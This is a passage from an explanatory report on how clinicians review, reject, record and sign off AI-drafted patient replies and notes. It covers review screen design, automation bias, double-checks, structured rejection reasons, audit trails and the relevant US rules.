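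The main drawback of judging first is the time it takes. A reviewer who wrote a complete reply before seeing the draft would have no use for the draft. A quicker method is to show the reviewer only the patient's message at first and have them choose whether to answer in writing, book an appointment, or call today. A reviewer who has just chosen "call today" should notice if the draft's advice is to wait and see. If the choice takes ten seconds, it adds 167 minutes across 1,000 drafts. This step would do little to catch a wrong dose, and neither Everett and colleagues nor the Columbia researchers tested anything so brief.

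### What to put beside the draft

Reviewers need to see the AI's source material to catch fabrications and omissions. In Everett and colleagues' trial, an AI response to one physician stated that a patient had a fever. The physician checked the case description, which gave a temperature of 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F, and the AI's reply acknowledged the error.

Google researchers designed a review screen to meet this need. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text about their symptoms but must not give them individual medical advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A physician later reviews both on the screen, which the researchers call the clinician cockpit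 and designed with the help of ten physicians.

The patient's main complaint appears at the top of the cockpit, with the full interview transcript on the left. The note is in the middle, in four parts that separate what the patient reported, what someone measured, the assessment and the plan. The drafted message is on the right. The physician can edit the message and every part of the note, but not the transcript. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician reading only the note would see a reasonable argument for the wrong conclusion, but might find the missing symptom by checking the transcript.

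An explanation from the AI is a poor substitute for this material. It may help an expert follow the AI's reasoning, and the Columbia report describes physicians using explanations to check their own thinking. But the same model writes the explanation and the answer, so both can be fluent and wrong. Since showing explanations first has been found to increase deference, it may be better to hide them until the reviewer asks. Physicians reviewing g-AMIE's notes often deleted its justification of the diagnosis to make the note shorter.

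Showing more material gives the reviewer more to read, so for drafted replies the screen could show the patient's message in full and the exact chart items the model received, with a link to the rest of the chart. A reviewer could then see, for instance, that the medication list was three months old without searching the whole record.

### How to mark doubt

Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with 72 physicians trained in AI. As in the 2025 trial, they diagnosed six cases and could consult an AI, this time ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in its recommendations for three of them.

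One group saw two extra cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a confidence rating for the particular recommendation, averaged from three AI models and shown with a traffic light. Under the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light is red when the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange when it is higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. Qazi and colleagues report in their preprint that the physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

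The result is encouraging, but the benefit could be small, and the trial tested both cues together. The traffic light also brings in further AI opinions on whether the first one is right, so it is more than a nudge. Physicians may have thought harder when they saw red, or they may have followed the light instead of the recommendation. The light may also work better on planted errors than on real ones, because other models can probably spot an error planted in an otherwise sound recommendation more easily than a mistake they are all inclined to make. One of the three models giving ratings was GPT-5.1 itself.

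Any marking also changes how people read the unmarked drafts. Suppose the clinic group's software flags 100 of the 1,000 drafts, and these contain 18 of the 30 wrong ones. Reviewers read the flagged drafts with extra care and catch 90% of the errors in them. Without flags, careful reviewers catch 80% everywhere. The flags therefore help only if reviewers still catch more than 65% of the errors in the unflagged drafts:

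0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 65% = 80%

If reviewers relax when a draft has no flag and catch only half of its errors, overall detection falls to 74% and flagging has made review worse. Leaving out the green light may reduce this risk, but reviewers will soon learn to read a missing flag the same way. The group would have to measure detection separately for flagged and unflagged drafts.

### Which actions to offer

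Vedadi and colleagues tested the cockpit in a simulation with 60 invented patients played by actors. Each actor had separate text consultations with g-AMIE, a primary care physician with a few years' experience, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians were also barred from giving individual advice and wrote the same kind of note. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing whether an AI or a person had done the interview. They could edit the note and message, authorise the message, or ask for a follow-up consultation instead.

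The reviewers authorised g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases (93.3%). Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text, though the consultation times came from an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

The edits were less successful. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE's diagnoses before and after review, and the reviewers' edits improved them in four cases, made them worse in 13 and left their quality unchanged in 43. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 20. The raters also thought the patient message had not been edited appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Yet the reviewers believed that about 40% of the sections they read, across all three groups, needed a clinically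 significant change.

Part of the explanation may be that g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was already correct in 81.7% of cases, which left more room to make its diagnoses worse than to improve them. By contrast, edits generally improved the human clinicians' diagnoses. The ratings may also have missed useful work by the reviewers, who consistently removed details that g-AMIE had invented and often added safety advice or a recommendation for more urgent care, where physicians may reasonably disagree.

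The actions available to reviewers probably affected their decisions too. In interviews, reviewers said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care. A reviewer who needs one more fact, such as whether the pain spreads to the shoulder, must either authorise a message without it or ask for a whole new consultation. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers might have decided differently if the screen had been designed differently.

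The reviewers rated the experience of reviewing g-AMIE as fair or better in 80% of cases, but reading and editing the notes took significant effort. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the length of the notes added to the mental load, and they call for measuring it more accurately. They interviewed only seven of the reviewers about this.

Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, also list other limits. The scenarios had known answers and did not represent an ordinary clinic's patients, text leaves out much of a real consultation, and the reviewers had no specific training for the task. The researchers warn against treating the study as a fair comparison between AI and clinicians, because the clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way designed around AI.

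For the clinic group, the cheapest improvement is probably to give reviewers more options. Besides starting with the draft or a blank reply, they should be able to send the patient a short question, book an appointment, or pass the message to a colleague. If passing a draft on took 30 seconds, the self-interested reviewer in the earlier payoff example would do so once the chance that the draft was wrong reached about 8%, instead of 67%. The organisation would still have to pay for the colleague's time to write the reply, and reviewers might pass on tedious messages as well as doubtful ones.

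### When a second person should look

A second reviewer may not reduce errors if the first reviewer influences their check. Hospitals have long used second checks for medicines, and two nurses often check a dose before one of them gives it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. The nurses nearly always carried out the double-checks that the rules required, which took an average of 6.4 minutes each, but rarely did so independently. More often the check was *primed*, meaning that the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse. Errors were no fewer and no less serious with primed double-checks than with a check by one nurse.

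The systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that only about 1% of checks are fully independent, even where over 90% of nurses follow the double-checking rule. A nurse who hears "this is five milligrams, can you check?" already knows the expected answer. In an independent check, the second nurse starts from the original order, compares it with the prepared dose, and sees the first nurse's result only after finishing.

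Independent checks were too rare in the hospital study to judge whether they work. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found just 13 studies, of widely varying quality. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* summarises the review as finding insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. However, Westbrook and colleagues found fewer and less serious errors when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to. Perhaps those nurses were more careful anyway, but people may also give more attention to a check that someone asks for than to one that happens hundreds of times a week.

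The same mistake is easy to make in software. A reply labelled "approved by Dr Patel", with her edits highlighted, primes the second reviewer. They should see the patient's message, the chart and the reply as it would be sent, and learn what the first reviewer decided only after recording their own decision.

Even an independent second check takes a lot of time if it covers every draft. When the clinic group's reviewers read all 1,000 drafts properly, they miss six of the 30 wrong ones. A second careful reading of every draft would catch about five of those six and take another 1,000 minutes, or nearly three and a half hours per error caught. The group could instead double-check only 50 drafts on risky subjects, such as blood thinners. If those 50 included six of the wrong drafts, the first reviewers would miss 1.2 of them on average, and the second reviewers would catch about one in 50 minutes.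 Both estimates are optimistic, because a second competent reader is more likely than average to miss an error that the first one missed.

### A review screen for the clinic group

The invented screen below applies these findings to the group's draft replies. The time estimates are assumptions.

| On the screen | Finding behind it | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's message appears alone. The reviewer chooses "answer in writing", "book an appointment" or "call today" before the draft appears. | Physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first (Columbia DBMI). | Ten seconds per draft |
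| The software writes the draft in advance and never receives the reviewer's choice. | An AI that saw physicians' answers often repeated their diagnoses (Everett and colleagues). | Almost none |
| The message and the chart items that the model received stay beside the draft. Any AI explanation stays hidden until the reviewer asks for it. | Reviewers with the transcript alongside consistently removed invented details (Vedadi and colleagues). | More to read |
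| Drafts have a length limit. | g-AMIE's longer notes took slightly longer to review (Vedadi and colleagues). | A short draft may omit something useful |
| A flag marks doubtful drafts. There is no green light. | Physicians reasoned better with accuracy cues and a traffic light (Qazi and colleagues). | Less care with unflagged drafts |
| The reviewer can send, edit, start blank, ask the patient a question, book an appointment or pass the message on. A rejection opens a short reason field. | Reviewers wanted more ways to reach the patient (Vedadi and colleagues). | Colleagues' time |
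| A second reviewer checks replies on listed high-risk subjects, or on request, without seeing the first decision. | Primed double-checks were no better than single checks (Westbrook and colleagues). | One minute for about 5% of drafts |

In the San Diego elbow case, the physician would have read about the elbow and chosen "book an appointment" before seeing the draft's suggestion of an x-ray. The line telling the patient that a physician had "reviewed and edited" the reply would have appeared only after someone had reviewed and edited it.

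Most of the findings in the table come from diagnostic cases or medicines rather than replies to patients, and nobody has tested the elements together. The group could have half of its reviewers do the first step and compare how many seeded errors each half catches. If a fair trial shows no difference, the group should drop the step to save the ten seconds it takes.

Those seconds affect how many drafts the group can handle. With 60 seconds for proper reading, ten for the first choice and a second check on one draft in 20, a draft takes 73 seconds on average. At the starting volume of 100 a day, that is about 12 minutes for each of the ten reviewers. The group's 400 minutes would run out at around 330 drafts, a third of the planned 1,000.

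## How to record why something was rejected

When a reviewer in the clinic group rejects a draft, the screen opens a short field for the reason. The San Diego physician who removed the x-ray advice from the elbow reply had no such field, so anyone who wanted to learn from the change would have had to compare the draft with the reply and guess why the physician made it. A field wouldn't have helped much if the physician had just typed "wrong" to get to the next message.

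### What a useful reason contains

The recorded reason should let someone who wasn't there judge whether the rejection was right and look for the same fault in other drafts. The table shows how the physician might have filled in a five-field form.

| Field | Entry for the elbow reply | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | Suggested an x-ray or physical therapy before anyone had examined the elbow | Reviewer |
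| Evidence | The message mentions no fall or blow | Reviewer, by marking a line in the message or chart |
| Correction | Come in for an examination first | Software, from the difference between draft and reply |
| Possible harm | Low: an unnecessary x-ray | Reviewer, with one tap |
| System version | Exact model and prompts | Software |

Each rejection record would include the AI system's version, which is needed to tell whether a fault began with an update, and the level of harm, so that trivial errors don't count as much as dangerous ones. The software would also add the reviewer's identity and the time.

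The form has to be quick to fill in. In the earlier payoff example, where giving a reason took one minute, a purely self-interested reviewer rejected only drafts that were more than 67% likely to be wrong. That threshold would fall to 54% if the reason took 15 seconds and rise to 100% if it took three minutes. At three minutes, the group would record very few rejections, even if the reasons given were excellent.

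### Why clinicians change what AI writes

The difference between a draft and the final text shows what a reviewer changed, but often not why. A doctor who replaces "due to" with "likely due to" may be correcting an overconfident diagnosis or guarding against a lawsuit.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, asked 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, why they edited an ambient scribe's notes. Seventeen mentioned correcting errors, such as a spouse's transplant that the scribe had attributed to the patient. But 25 mentioned adding details that their specialty needs, 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidential requirements, and 26 wanted a more professional or concise note. One clinician had learned, for legal protection, to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out. A neurosurgeon had to show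 that a patient had tried enough weeks of physical therapy before an insurer would approve an operation.

These figures are counts of people, so they don't show how common each kind of edit is. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counted 713 edits in 200 notes. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3% and medicines in 27.3%. Only 4.1% changed how certain the note sounded, although many of the interviewed clinicians had described such changes as routine.

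The clinic group's form therefore has to separate drafts that are wrong from drafts the reviewer would have written differently. At the assumed error rate, 1,200 drafts should contain about 36 errors that could change care. If reviewers reject 120 drafts, at least about 84 of those rejections are for something less serious.

### Codes, free text or both

Fixed codes are quick to choose and easy to count, but people can choose them without thinking. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million medicine warnings that staff overrode in two Saudi Arabian hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of the overrides and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. That code may often have been true, but it records who agreed to the override, not why. Free text was no more informative, as staff typed something for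 fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "S" or "CCCC".

A menu also fails if it lacks the real reason. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about blood pressure treatment in patients with chronic kidney disease, which doctors overrode 742 times. In 88% of those cases, they chose an option promising to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient later. Such a promise is an easy way to dismiss the alert, whether or not the doctor means it. The menu had no option for a patient who couldn't tolerate the drug or a doctor who disagreed with the advice, but both reasons appeared in the 98 comments doctors typed.

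Even a sincere reason is wasted if no one who can act on it sees it. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that some reasons left the matter to another person, although other users often can't see these reasons. Many of the reasons were that the alert was inaccurate.

At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student researcher noticed by chance that some override comments were angry. In *Cranky comments* (2018), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then investigated the 120 alert rules that had at least ten comments. They read a sample of the comments on each rule and checked them against patients' charts and the rule's logic. Sixty-two rules were broken and another 13 needed improvement. These 75 rules were more than a quarter of all the rules that fired during the study.

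One rule, meant to warn doctors about low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin, also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the hospital network fixed it, the alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. A clinician had written "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" in response to another rule, which recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one, because it did not classify carvedilol as a beta blocker.

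A high rate of comments did not indicate that a rule was faulty. Eight of the 20 rules with the highest rates were faulty, while a random 20 would have included about 12. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by how many of their comments contained annoyed words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 were faulty. They built the word list from the same comments, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also counted a rule as faulty after a single misfire. An AI model's mistakes may be harder to trace than a faulty rule's, but people could still use the comments to see where to start.

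The comments averaged only 25 characters, and the network decided its staff could read all of them every day. A clinic group with 120 rejections a week could do the same.

A mixture of codes and free text seems best, provided the codes are few and clearly different. In the Irvine study of edits, eight trained coders using 11 codes agreed only moderately (0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Reviewers with a minute per draft are unlikely to do better. The clinic group could offer five codes (wrong fact, missing fact, unsafe advice, style, other), with none selected in advance, and ask for a sentence only when the error could change care. Checking a weekly sample of "style" rejections should show whether reviewers are choosing that code to avoid writing the sentence.

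There is less evidence on whether people's stated reasons are true. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews whether clinicians were right to override alerts, but a doctor can be right to override an alert and still select a false reason. The chart checks in Boston came closer to testing the reasons themselves, but they were meant to find faulty rules.

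An organisation can check some of the reasons its staff record with little effort. If a doctor overrode an alert because they planned to repeat a blood pressure measurement, the chart should contain a second measurement. If a reviewer rejected a draft because it named the wrong medicine, the final reply should say something different about medicines.

### How AI systems respond to a reason

Some clinical AI systems make a series of recommendations about the same patient, so a reviewer's reason for rejecting one can go straight back to the AI. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of feedback by replaying 300 cases step by step: 96 heart patients from a Chinese hospital, 96 from an American hospital database and 108 teaching cases. The study tested seven AI systems, but only four of them on the American and teaching cases. At each step, a system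 received only the results available by then and made recommendations about tests, treatment and whether the patient should stay in hospital.

When a system made its first serious error, the researchers froze the case and ran the next two steps four times, changing only the feedback. One run gave the system no feedback, and the others gave it a bare instruction to reconsider, a structured correction, or the same correction in ordinary prose. The correction explained the problem, the right action and the clinical reason for it. Clinicians rated the results for a sample of 150 errors without knowing which feedback the system had received.

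| Result | No feedback | Bare rejection | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original error gone at the next step | 24.0% | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two steps | 16.0% | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A rejection without a reason was barely more effective than no feedback. Corrections in ordinary prose worked as well as structured ones, at 72.6%, so the content of the correction mattered much more than its layout. Part of the improvement is unsurprising, because the correction told the system what to do and the clinicians then checked whether the error remained. A stricter measure also required the whole next decision to be defensible and free of potentially unsafe elements. By that measure, recovery rose from 15.0% after a rejection without a reason to 56.0% after a structured correction.

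Only 39.6% of the structured corrections led to a safe recovery with no new unsafe problem in the next two steps. The rates of new problems after structured corrections and bare rejections differed by 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1), so the true difference could be small.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after a structured correction and 13% after a bare rejection. By a rough calculation, such claims account for about a third of the extra problems. Others may have arisen because a system that changes its plan has more chances to make a new mistake. Either way, a reviewer who corrects such a system needs to check its next few recommendations too.

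An AI model drafted the corrections, and the clinicians rated 72% of them as valid and 9% as introducing a new risk. An AI judge had identified the 150 original errors, but the clinicians' ratings confirmed only 84 of them. Among those 84, the structured correction's advantage in removing the error was slightly larger, at 54 percentage points. The researchers drew their sample from a pool of errors, about four fifths of which came from smaller models that a hospital could run on its own computers, so the latest large models may respond differently.

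Ten of the clinicians rated the same 50 decisions and often disagreed about whether each contained an error. Their agreement was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance. A rejection reason is therefore one person's judgement, so the record should include the evidence behind it.

The trial measured how AI systems continue with the same patient after feedback. It did not measure whether hospitals learn from recorded reasons or make fewer errors the following month. In the clinic group, the drafting tool never receives the reasons, so they help future patients only if someone reads them and changes the prompts, the data or the model.

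### One hundred and twenty rejections in a week

Suppose the clinic group now produces 1,200 drafts a week, and on Monday the vendor's update goes live in half of its clinics. That week, rejections coded as wrong medicine information rise from 10 to 45, while rejections under all other codes fall from 110 to 75. Chance alone would almost never produce such a jump, but the total number of rejections stays at 120 and doesn't show it.

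The increased use of the medicine code could have two very different causes. The update may be sending the model medicines that patients have stopped taking, or it may have moved the medicine code to the top of every reviewer's menu, where hurried people click it first. The second explanation is plausible because the other codes fell by as much as this one rose. The full records of the 45 rejections can show which explanation is right.

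| Field | If the model receives old medicines | If the code moved up the menu |
|---|---|---|
| System version | 40 from the new version, five from the old | About equal numbers from each |
| What was wrong | 32 name a medicine the patient had stopped | Mixed complaints, many about tone |
| Evidence | Stop dates in the chart | Mostly blank |
| Correction | Reviewer removed the medicine | Medicines unchanged |
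| Remedy | Return to the old version | Fix the menu and recode the week |

If the records point to old medicines, the rise from 10 to 45 understates the problem, because only half of the drafts came from the new version. Reviewers used the code for five of the old version's 600 drafts (0.8%) and 40 of the new version's 600 (6.7%), an eightfold difference.

The harm field shows how urgent the problem is. If four of the 32 drafts told patients to keep taking a blood thinner that a doctor had stopped, the tool's owner should return to the old version that day. If all 32 mentioned a discontinued hand cream, the fix could wait for the vendor.

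These 32 are only the errors that reviewers caught. If reviewers catch 80% of such errors, about eight more replies went out with the same fault. A precise reason lets staff limit their search to the new version's replies to patients who recently stopped a medicine, whereas with only a code they would have to reread hundreds of replies.

### The American rule on exporting feedback

A hospital can only do this kind of analysis if it can export the reasons from its software. In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems. Since January 2025, its basic definition of a certified record system has included rule 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), which covers software that supports clinical decisions. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) lists what the system must be able to export in a computer-readable format: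 the intervention, the action taken, any feedback the user gave, the user, the date and the location.

This is a useful minimum, but it doesn't specifically require the system version, the evidence or the possible harm. Clinicians can also choose to give no feedback. According to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), the feedback requirement applies to "evidence-based" support. ONC has a separate "predictive" category for technology that learns relationships from training data, which better describes most clinical AI. A hospital could therefore have an export of feedback about its old drug alerts but no feedback about its new AI.

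ONC has since cut back the rule. Its HTI-5 final rule, published in October 2026 and effective from 28 December, removes the requirements for developers to supply background information about decision support tools and to manage the risks of predictive ones, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Those requirements are separate from the feedback export, but a hospital should check the final wording before relying on the export. Developers may still have obligations under their customers' contracts, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). A hospital can use its contract to require an export that covers AI tools and contains all five fields.

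### Recording why a committee refused a system

The same fields work when a committee refuses a whole system. Suppose the clinic group's committee tests an ambient scribe on 100 recorded consultations. Before the test, it sets a limit of four notes with a serious omission, and the scribe produces nine. The committee could tell the vendor that the scribe is "not accurate enough", or it could write this:

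| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What was wrong | Nine of 100 notes left out a symptom or a change of medicine that could alter care. The limit was four. |
| Evidence | The nine recordings and notes, with two clinicians' assessments of each |
| Correction needed | From the vendor: no more than four such notes in a new test of 100. From the group: paid time for doctors to check notes, which this year's budget doesn't cover. |
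| Possible harm | A missed follow-up, or treatment based on an old dose |
| System version | Exact model and settings tested |

Six months later, the vendor returns with a new version that it says is 40% more accurate. The committee can ignore the percentage and repeat its test. The committee should use new recordings, because the vendor may have adjusted the scribe to handle the nine it failed. A scribe that hadn't improved would still pass about one time in 20, so if the new version only just passes, the committee might ask for another 100 notes.

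The committee should also repeat the parts of the test that the first version passed. A vendor might reduce omissions by making the scribe record more, which could add invented details or make the notes too long to check. The committee should record any new fault as new, so that the vendor can tell whether it missed an original condition or the committee has added one.

Separating the vendor's corrections from the group's own also keeps readers from assuming that a scribe is ready for use once it passes the new test. It still isn't ready if doctors have no time to check its notes, and the vendor can't fix that unless it improves the scribe enough to make checks unnecessary.

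The group also needs to keep its records of refusals where all its clinics can find them. Otherwise the vendor can offer the same version to another clinic, whose manager may not know about the nine failed notes.

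## How to tie each sign-off to a person and keep the audit trail

In the week of the vendor's update, the clinic group's reviewers caught 32 drafts that named a medicine the patient had stopped, and about eight more replies with the same fault probably went out. The group can't find those eight through the rejection form, because nobody rejected them. It also needs a record of accepted drafts that shows what the model wrote, what the reviewer saw and who sent the reply.

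### One complete record

The invented record below covers one of the 32 drafts. A patient asks whether to take her tablets on the morning of a dental appointment. The draft tells her to take apixaban, a blood thinner, as usual, although her doctor stopped it in March.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Draft 48213, for one patient |
| Input | The patient's message, with a copy of the medication list and appointments that the model received |
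| Original output | The full draft, including "take your apixaban as usual" |
| System version | Exact model, prompts and settings |
| What the reviewer opened | Message at 10:14:05, draft at 10:14:16, full chart at 10:14:40 |
| Edits | Removed the apixaban sentence; added that her doctor stopped it in March |
| Decision | Send with edits. Reason: unsafe advice, with the stop date as evidence |
| Signer | Dr Anita Patel, family physician, from her own account |
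| Time of signature | 10:15:32, by the server's clock |
| Meaning | "I read this reply, checked it against the message and chart, and take responsibility for it." |

Dr Patel supplies only the edits, the reason and the signature, and the software fills in the rest. Because blood thinners are on the group's high-risk list, a second reviewer then adds a separate entry with their own name, time and decision.

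The audit record has to include a copy of the model's input, not just a link to the chart. In this case the copy lists apixaban as a current medicine, while the chart has a stop date for it, so the fault was in the data that the update sent to the model. A link would lead an investigator to the correct list, and the model would appear to have invented the advice. The record also has to include the exact model version. If it had listed only "latest model", the group couldn't have found that reviewers reported medicine errors eight times as often in the new version's drafts.

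These facts are often stored in different places. The vendor may hold the model version and the original draft, while the clinic's record system holds the edits and the signature. If both systems store the same draft number, someone can match the two sets of records, as long as the contract gives the group access to the vendor's records.

### Why the original draft must survive the edit

If the software overwrites the draft with Dr Patel's text, the chart will contain a correct reply and no sign that the model got the medicine wrong. When a wrong sentence goes out, nobody will know whether the model wrote it or the reviewer added it. Reviewers do add errors, and in the simulation with Google's g-AMIE, their edits worsened more of the AI's diagnoses than they improved.

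Running the model again is a poor substitute for keeping the draft, because a language model can write different text from the same message and prompts, and the vendor may have retired the model version that wrote the draft.

Text drafts need little storage. If each draft and its input take up 20 kilobytes, 1,000 drafts a day add up to about five gigabytes over 250 working days a year. The greater risk is that a colleague or patient finds the wrong draft in the chart and follows it, so the original draft belongs in the audit trail, where the chart can link to it without displaying it.

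Ambient scribes pose a harder problem because their input is a recording of the consultation. Without the recording, nobody can later check whether the note left out a symptom. But an archive of recorded consultations is far more sensitive than an archive of drafts. An organisation could keep recordings for a few weeks, check a sample against the notes, and then delete them. After that, the original draft would still show what the reviewer changed, but not what the scribe and the reviewer both missed.

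### What the signature claims

A name and a time don't show whether a doctor signed to confirm that a note had arrived or that it was correct. The FDA's rules on electronic signatures, in eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), require each signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship.

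"Review" is still vague, since it could mean a glance or a comparison with the chart. The clinic group could use narrower wording and compare each claim with the log.

| Signature means | The signer's claim | Log entry that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The reply reached me | Someone else's account received it |
| Read | I read all of it | Signature two seconds after the draft appeared |
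| Checked | I compared it with the message and chart | The chart was never on the screen |
| Approved | I take responsibility for sending it | The signer had no authority to approve replies |

Only the last of these is a sign-off, and it means little unless the signer also read and checked the reply, so the group's wording combines all three claims. This makes the signature clearer, but a reviewer with 24 seconds per draft would be signing a false statement many times a day. An organisation that can't give reviewers time to check should choose wording they can honestly sign, and its committee should decide whether that wording is enough to justify keeping the system in use.

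### Shared accounts, absent colleagues and batches

Suppose a nurse sends three replies from a computer where Dr Patel is still logged in. The record shows exactly when the replies were sent but lists Dr Patel as the sender. This also casts doubt on her real signatures, because she could plausibly claim that someone else might have used her account for any of them. Part 11 forbids sharing or reassigning electronic signatures and requires controls that prevent signers from easily disowning a record.

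A ban on sharing logins will fail if logging in takes a minute. A badge reader that switches users in a second or two would remove most of the temptation to share. The software could also require proof of identity at each signature. Under Part 11, someone who signs several records in one session must use at least two components, such as a user name and password, for the first signature, and at least one that only they can use for each later signature. If entering a PIN takes three seconds, the average draft in the clinic group takes 76 seconds instead of 73, and the group's 400 minutes are enough for about 315 drafts a day instead of 330.

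A clinician who signs for a colleague should sign under their own name and note that they are acting on the colleague's behalf. If Dr Lee covers Dr Patel's inbox during her holiday, both the sign-off and the line that tells patients who reviewed the reply should name Dr Lee.

Batch sign-off can look more thorough in a log than it was. If a reviewer selects 50 replies at 17:58 and approves them with one click, but the software writes 50 separate signatures, a reader will see what appear to be 50 decisions. An accurate entry would record one action, list the 50 replies and show which of them the reviewer had opened. Batches are reasonable when the signature means "received", such as when a doctor confirms that 50 routine reports have arrived. Part 11 doesn't limit how many records one signing can cover, so an organisation has to set its own limit. The clinic group's committee has banned batch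 sign-off, and the simplest way to enforce the ban is a send button that works on one reply at a time.

### Access controls and tamper-evident logs

An audit trail is poor evidence if the people whose actions it records can rewrite it. Part 11 requires computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails, and changes must not hide previously recorded information. In the clinic group, reviewers could add entries but not alter them, so they would correct a mistake by adding an entry that refers to the earlier one. Administrators could open and close accounts but not sign replies. Part 11 goes further and requires organisations to set up signatures so that misusing someone else's would take at least two people.

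Access controls don't stop an administrator who can reach the underlying database. A *tamper-evident* log makes such a change detectable. The software calculates a short code, called a *hash*, from the contents of each entry and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of this entry = function(this entry + hash of the previous entry)

If an administrator changes the time of Dr Patel's signature from 10:15 to 10:45, the entry no longer matches its hash. The administrator could recalculate that hash, but then the next entry wouldn't match, so they would have to recalculate every later hash too. Someone with full control of the log could do that. To make this detectable, the software can send the latest hash each night to a safety office or outside company that the administrator doesn't control. A rewritten log would then end in a different hash from the one on file there.

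The hash on file protects only the entries that existed when the software sent it, and it reveals a change to them only if someone compares the hashes. Until the software sends the next hash, someone with full control could still rewrite newer entries unnoticed. The method also cannot reveal that the software failed to write an entry, or that an entry was false when first written. For example, a hash chain would preserve the nurse's three replies under Dr Patel's name.

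### How FHIR represents a sign-off

Hospitals often exchange data through Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard from HL7. Two of its record types suit an audit trail. One of them, *Provenance*, shows where a piece of information came from. For draft 48213, it could list the model as the device that wrote the draft and Dr Patel as the person who revised it, link the final reply to the original, and include her signature with a code for its meaning. It can also show that one person acted on behalf of another, as Dr Lee did.

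*AuditEvent* describes something that happened in a computer system, such as Dr Patel's account opening the chart at 10:14:40. An organisation needs it as well as Provenance, which would leave out a reviewer who opened a draft and did nothing. Working out who wrote which text from AuditEvent alone would be laborious.

FHIR has places to record these facts but leaves many of them optional. A Provenance record can be valid without a signature, and two hospitals can both use the standard while only one stores the prompt version. A purchasing contract should therefore list the required fields, not just "FHIR support".

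### American rules and clinical trials

Part 11 applies to electronic records that FDA regulations require and to those that organisations submit to the agency under the laws it administers. It doesn't cover an ordinary visit note or reply to a patient, but other American rules do. The HIPAA Security Rule requires health care organisations to give each user a unique identifier and to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient information, and Medicare requires hospitals to have the responsible person authenticate each entry in the chart. Neither specifically requires keeping an AI's original draft.

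Even where Part 11 applies, the FDA uses discretion in enforcing some of the provisions on audit trails, validation, retention and copying, though not the underlying rules that require the records, according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a vendor's guide.

Different rules apply when a clinical trial uses the chart. ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025) is the international standard for running trials. Its data section is for investigators, who run a trial at a hospital or clinic, and sponsors, who are responsible for the whole trial. According to *Final ICH E6(R3) Guideline on GCP released*, trial systems should preserve the first entry and any later change or deletion, with the reason where appropriate. Someone should also review the audit trail on a planned schedule, in detail that depends on the risk.

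These rules can also apply to a hospital's own record system. *Revision of ICH E6(R3)*, from the contract research company Allucent, quotes a requirement to document, generally before a trial starts, whether computer systems from clinical practice are fit for use in it. If the trial takes patients' symptoms from notes that an AI scribe drafts, that assessment should cover whether the hospital can tell the scribe's words from the doctor's.

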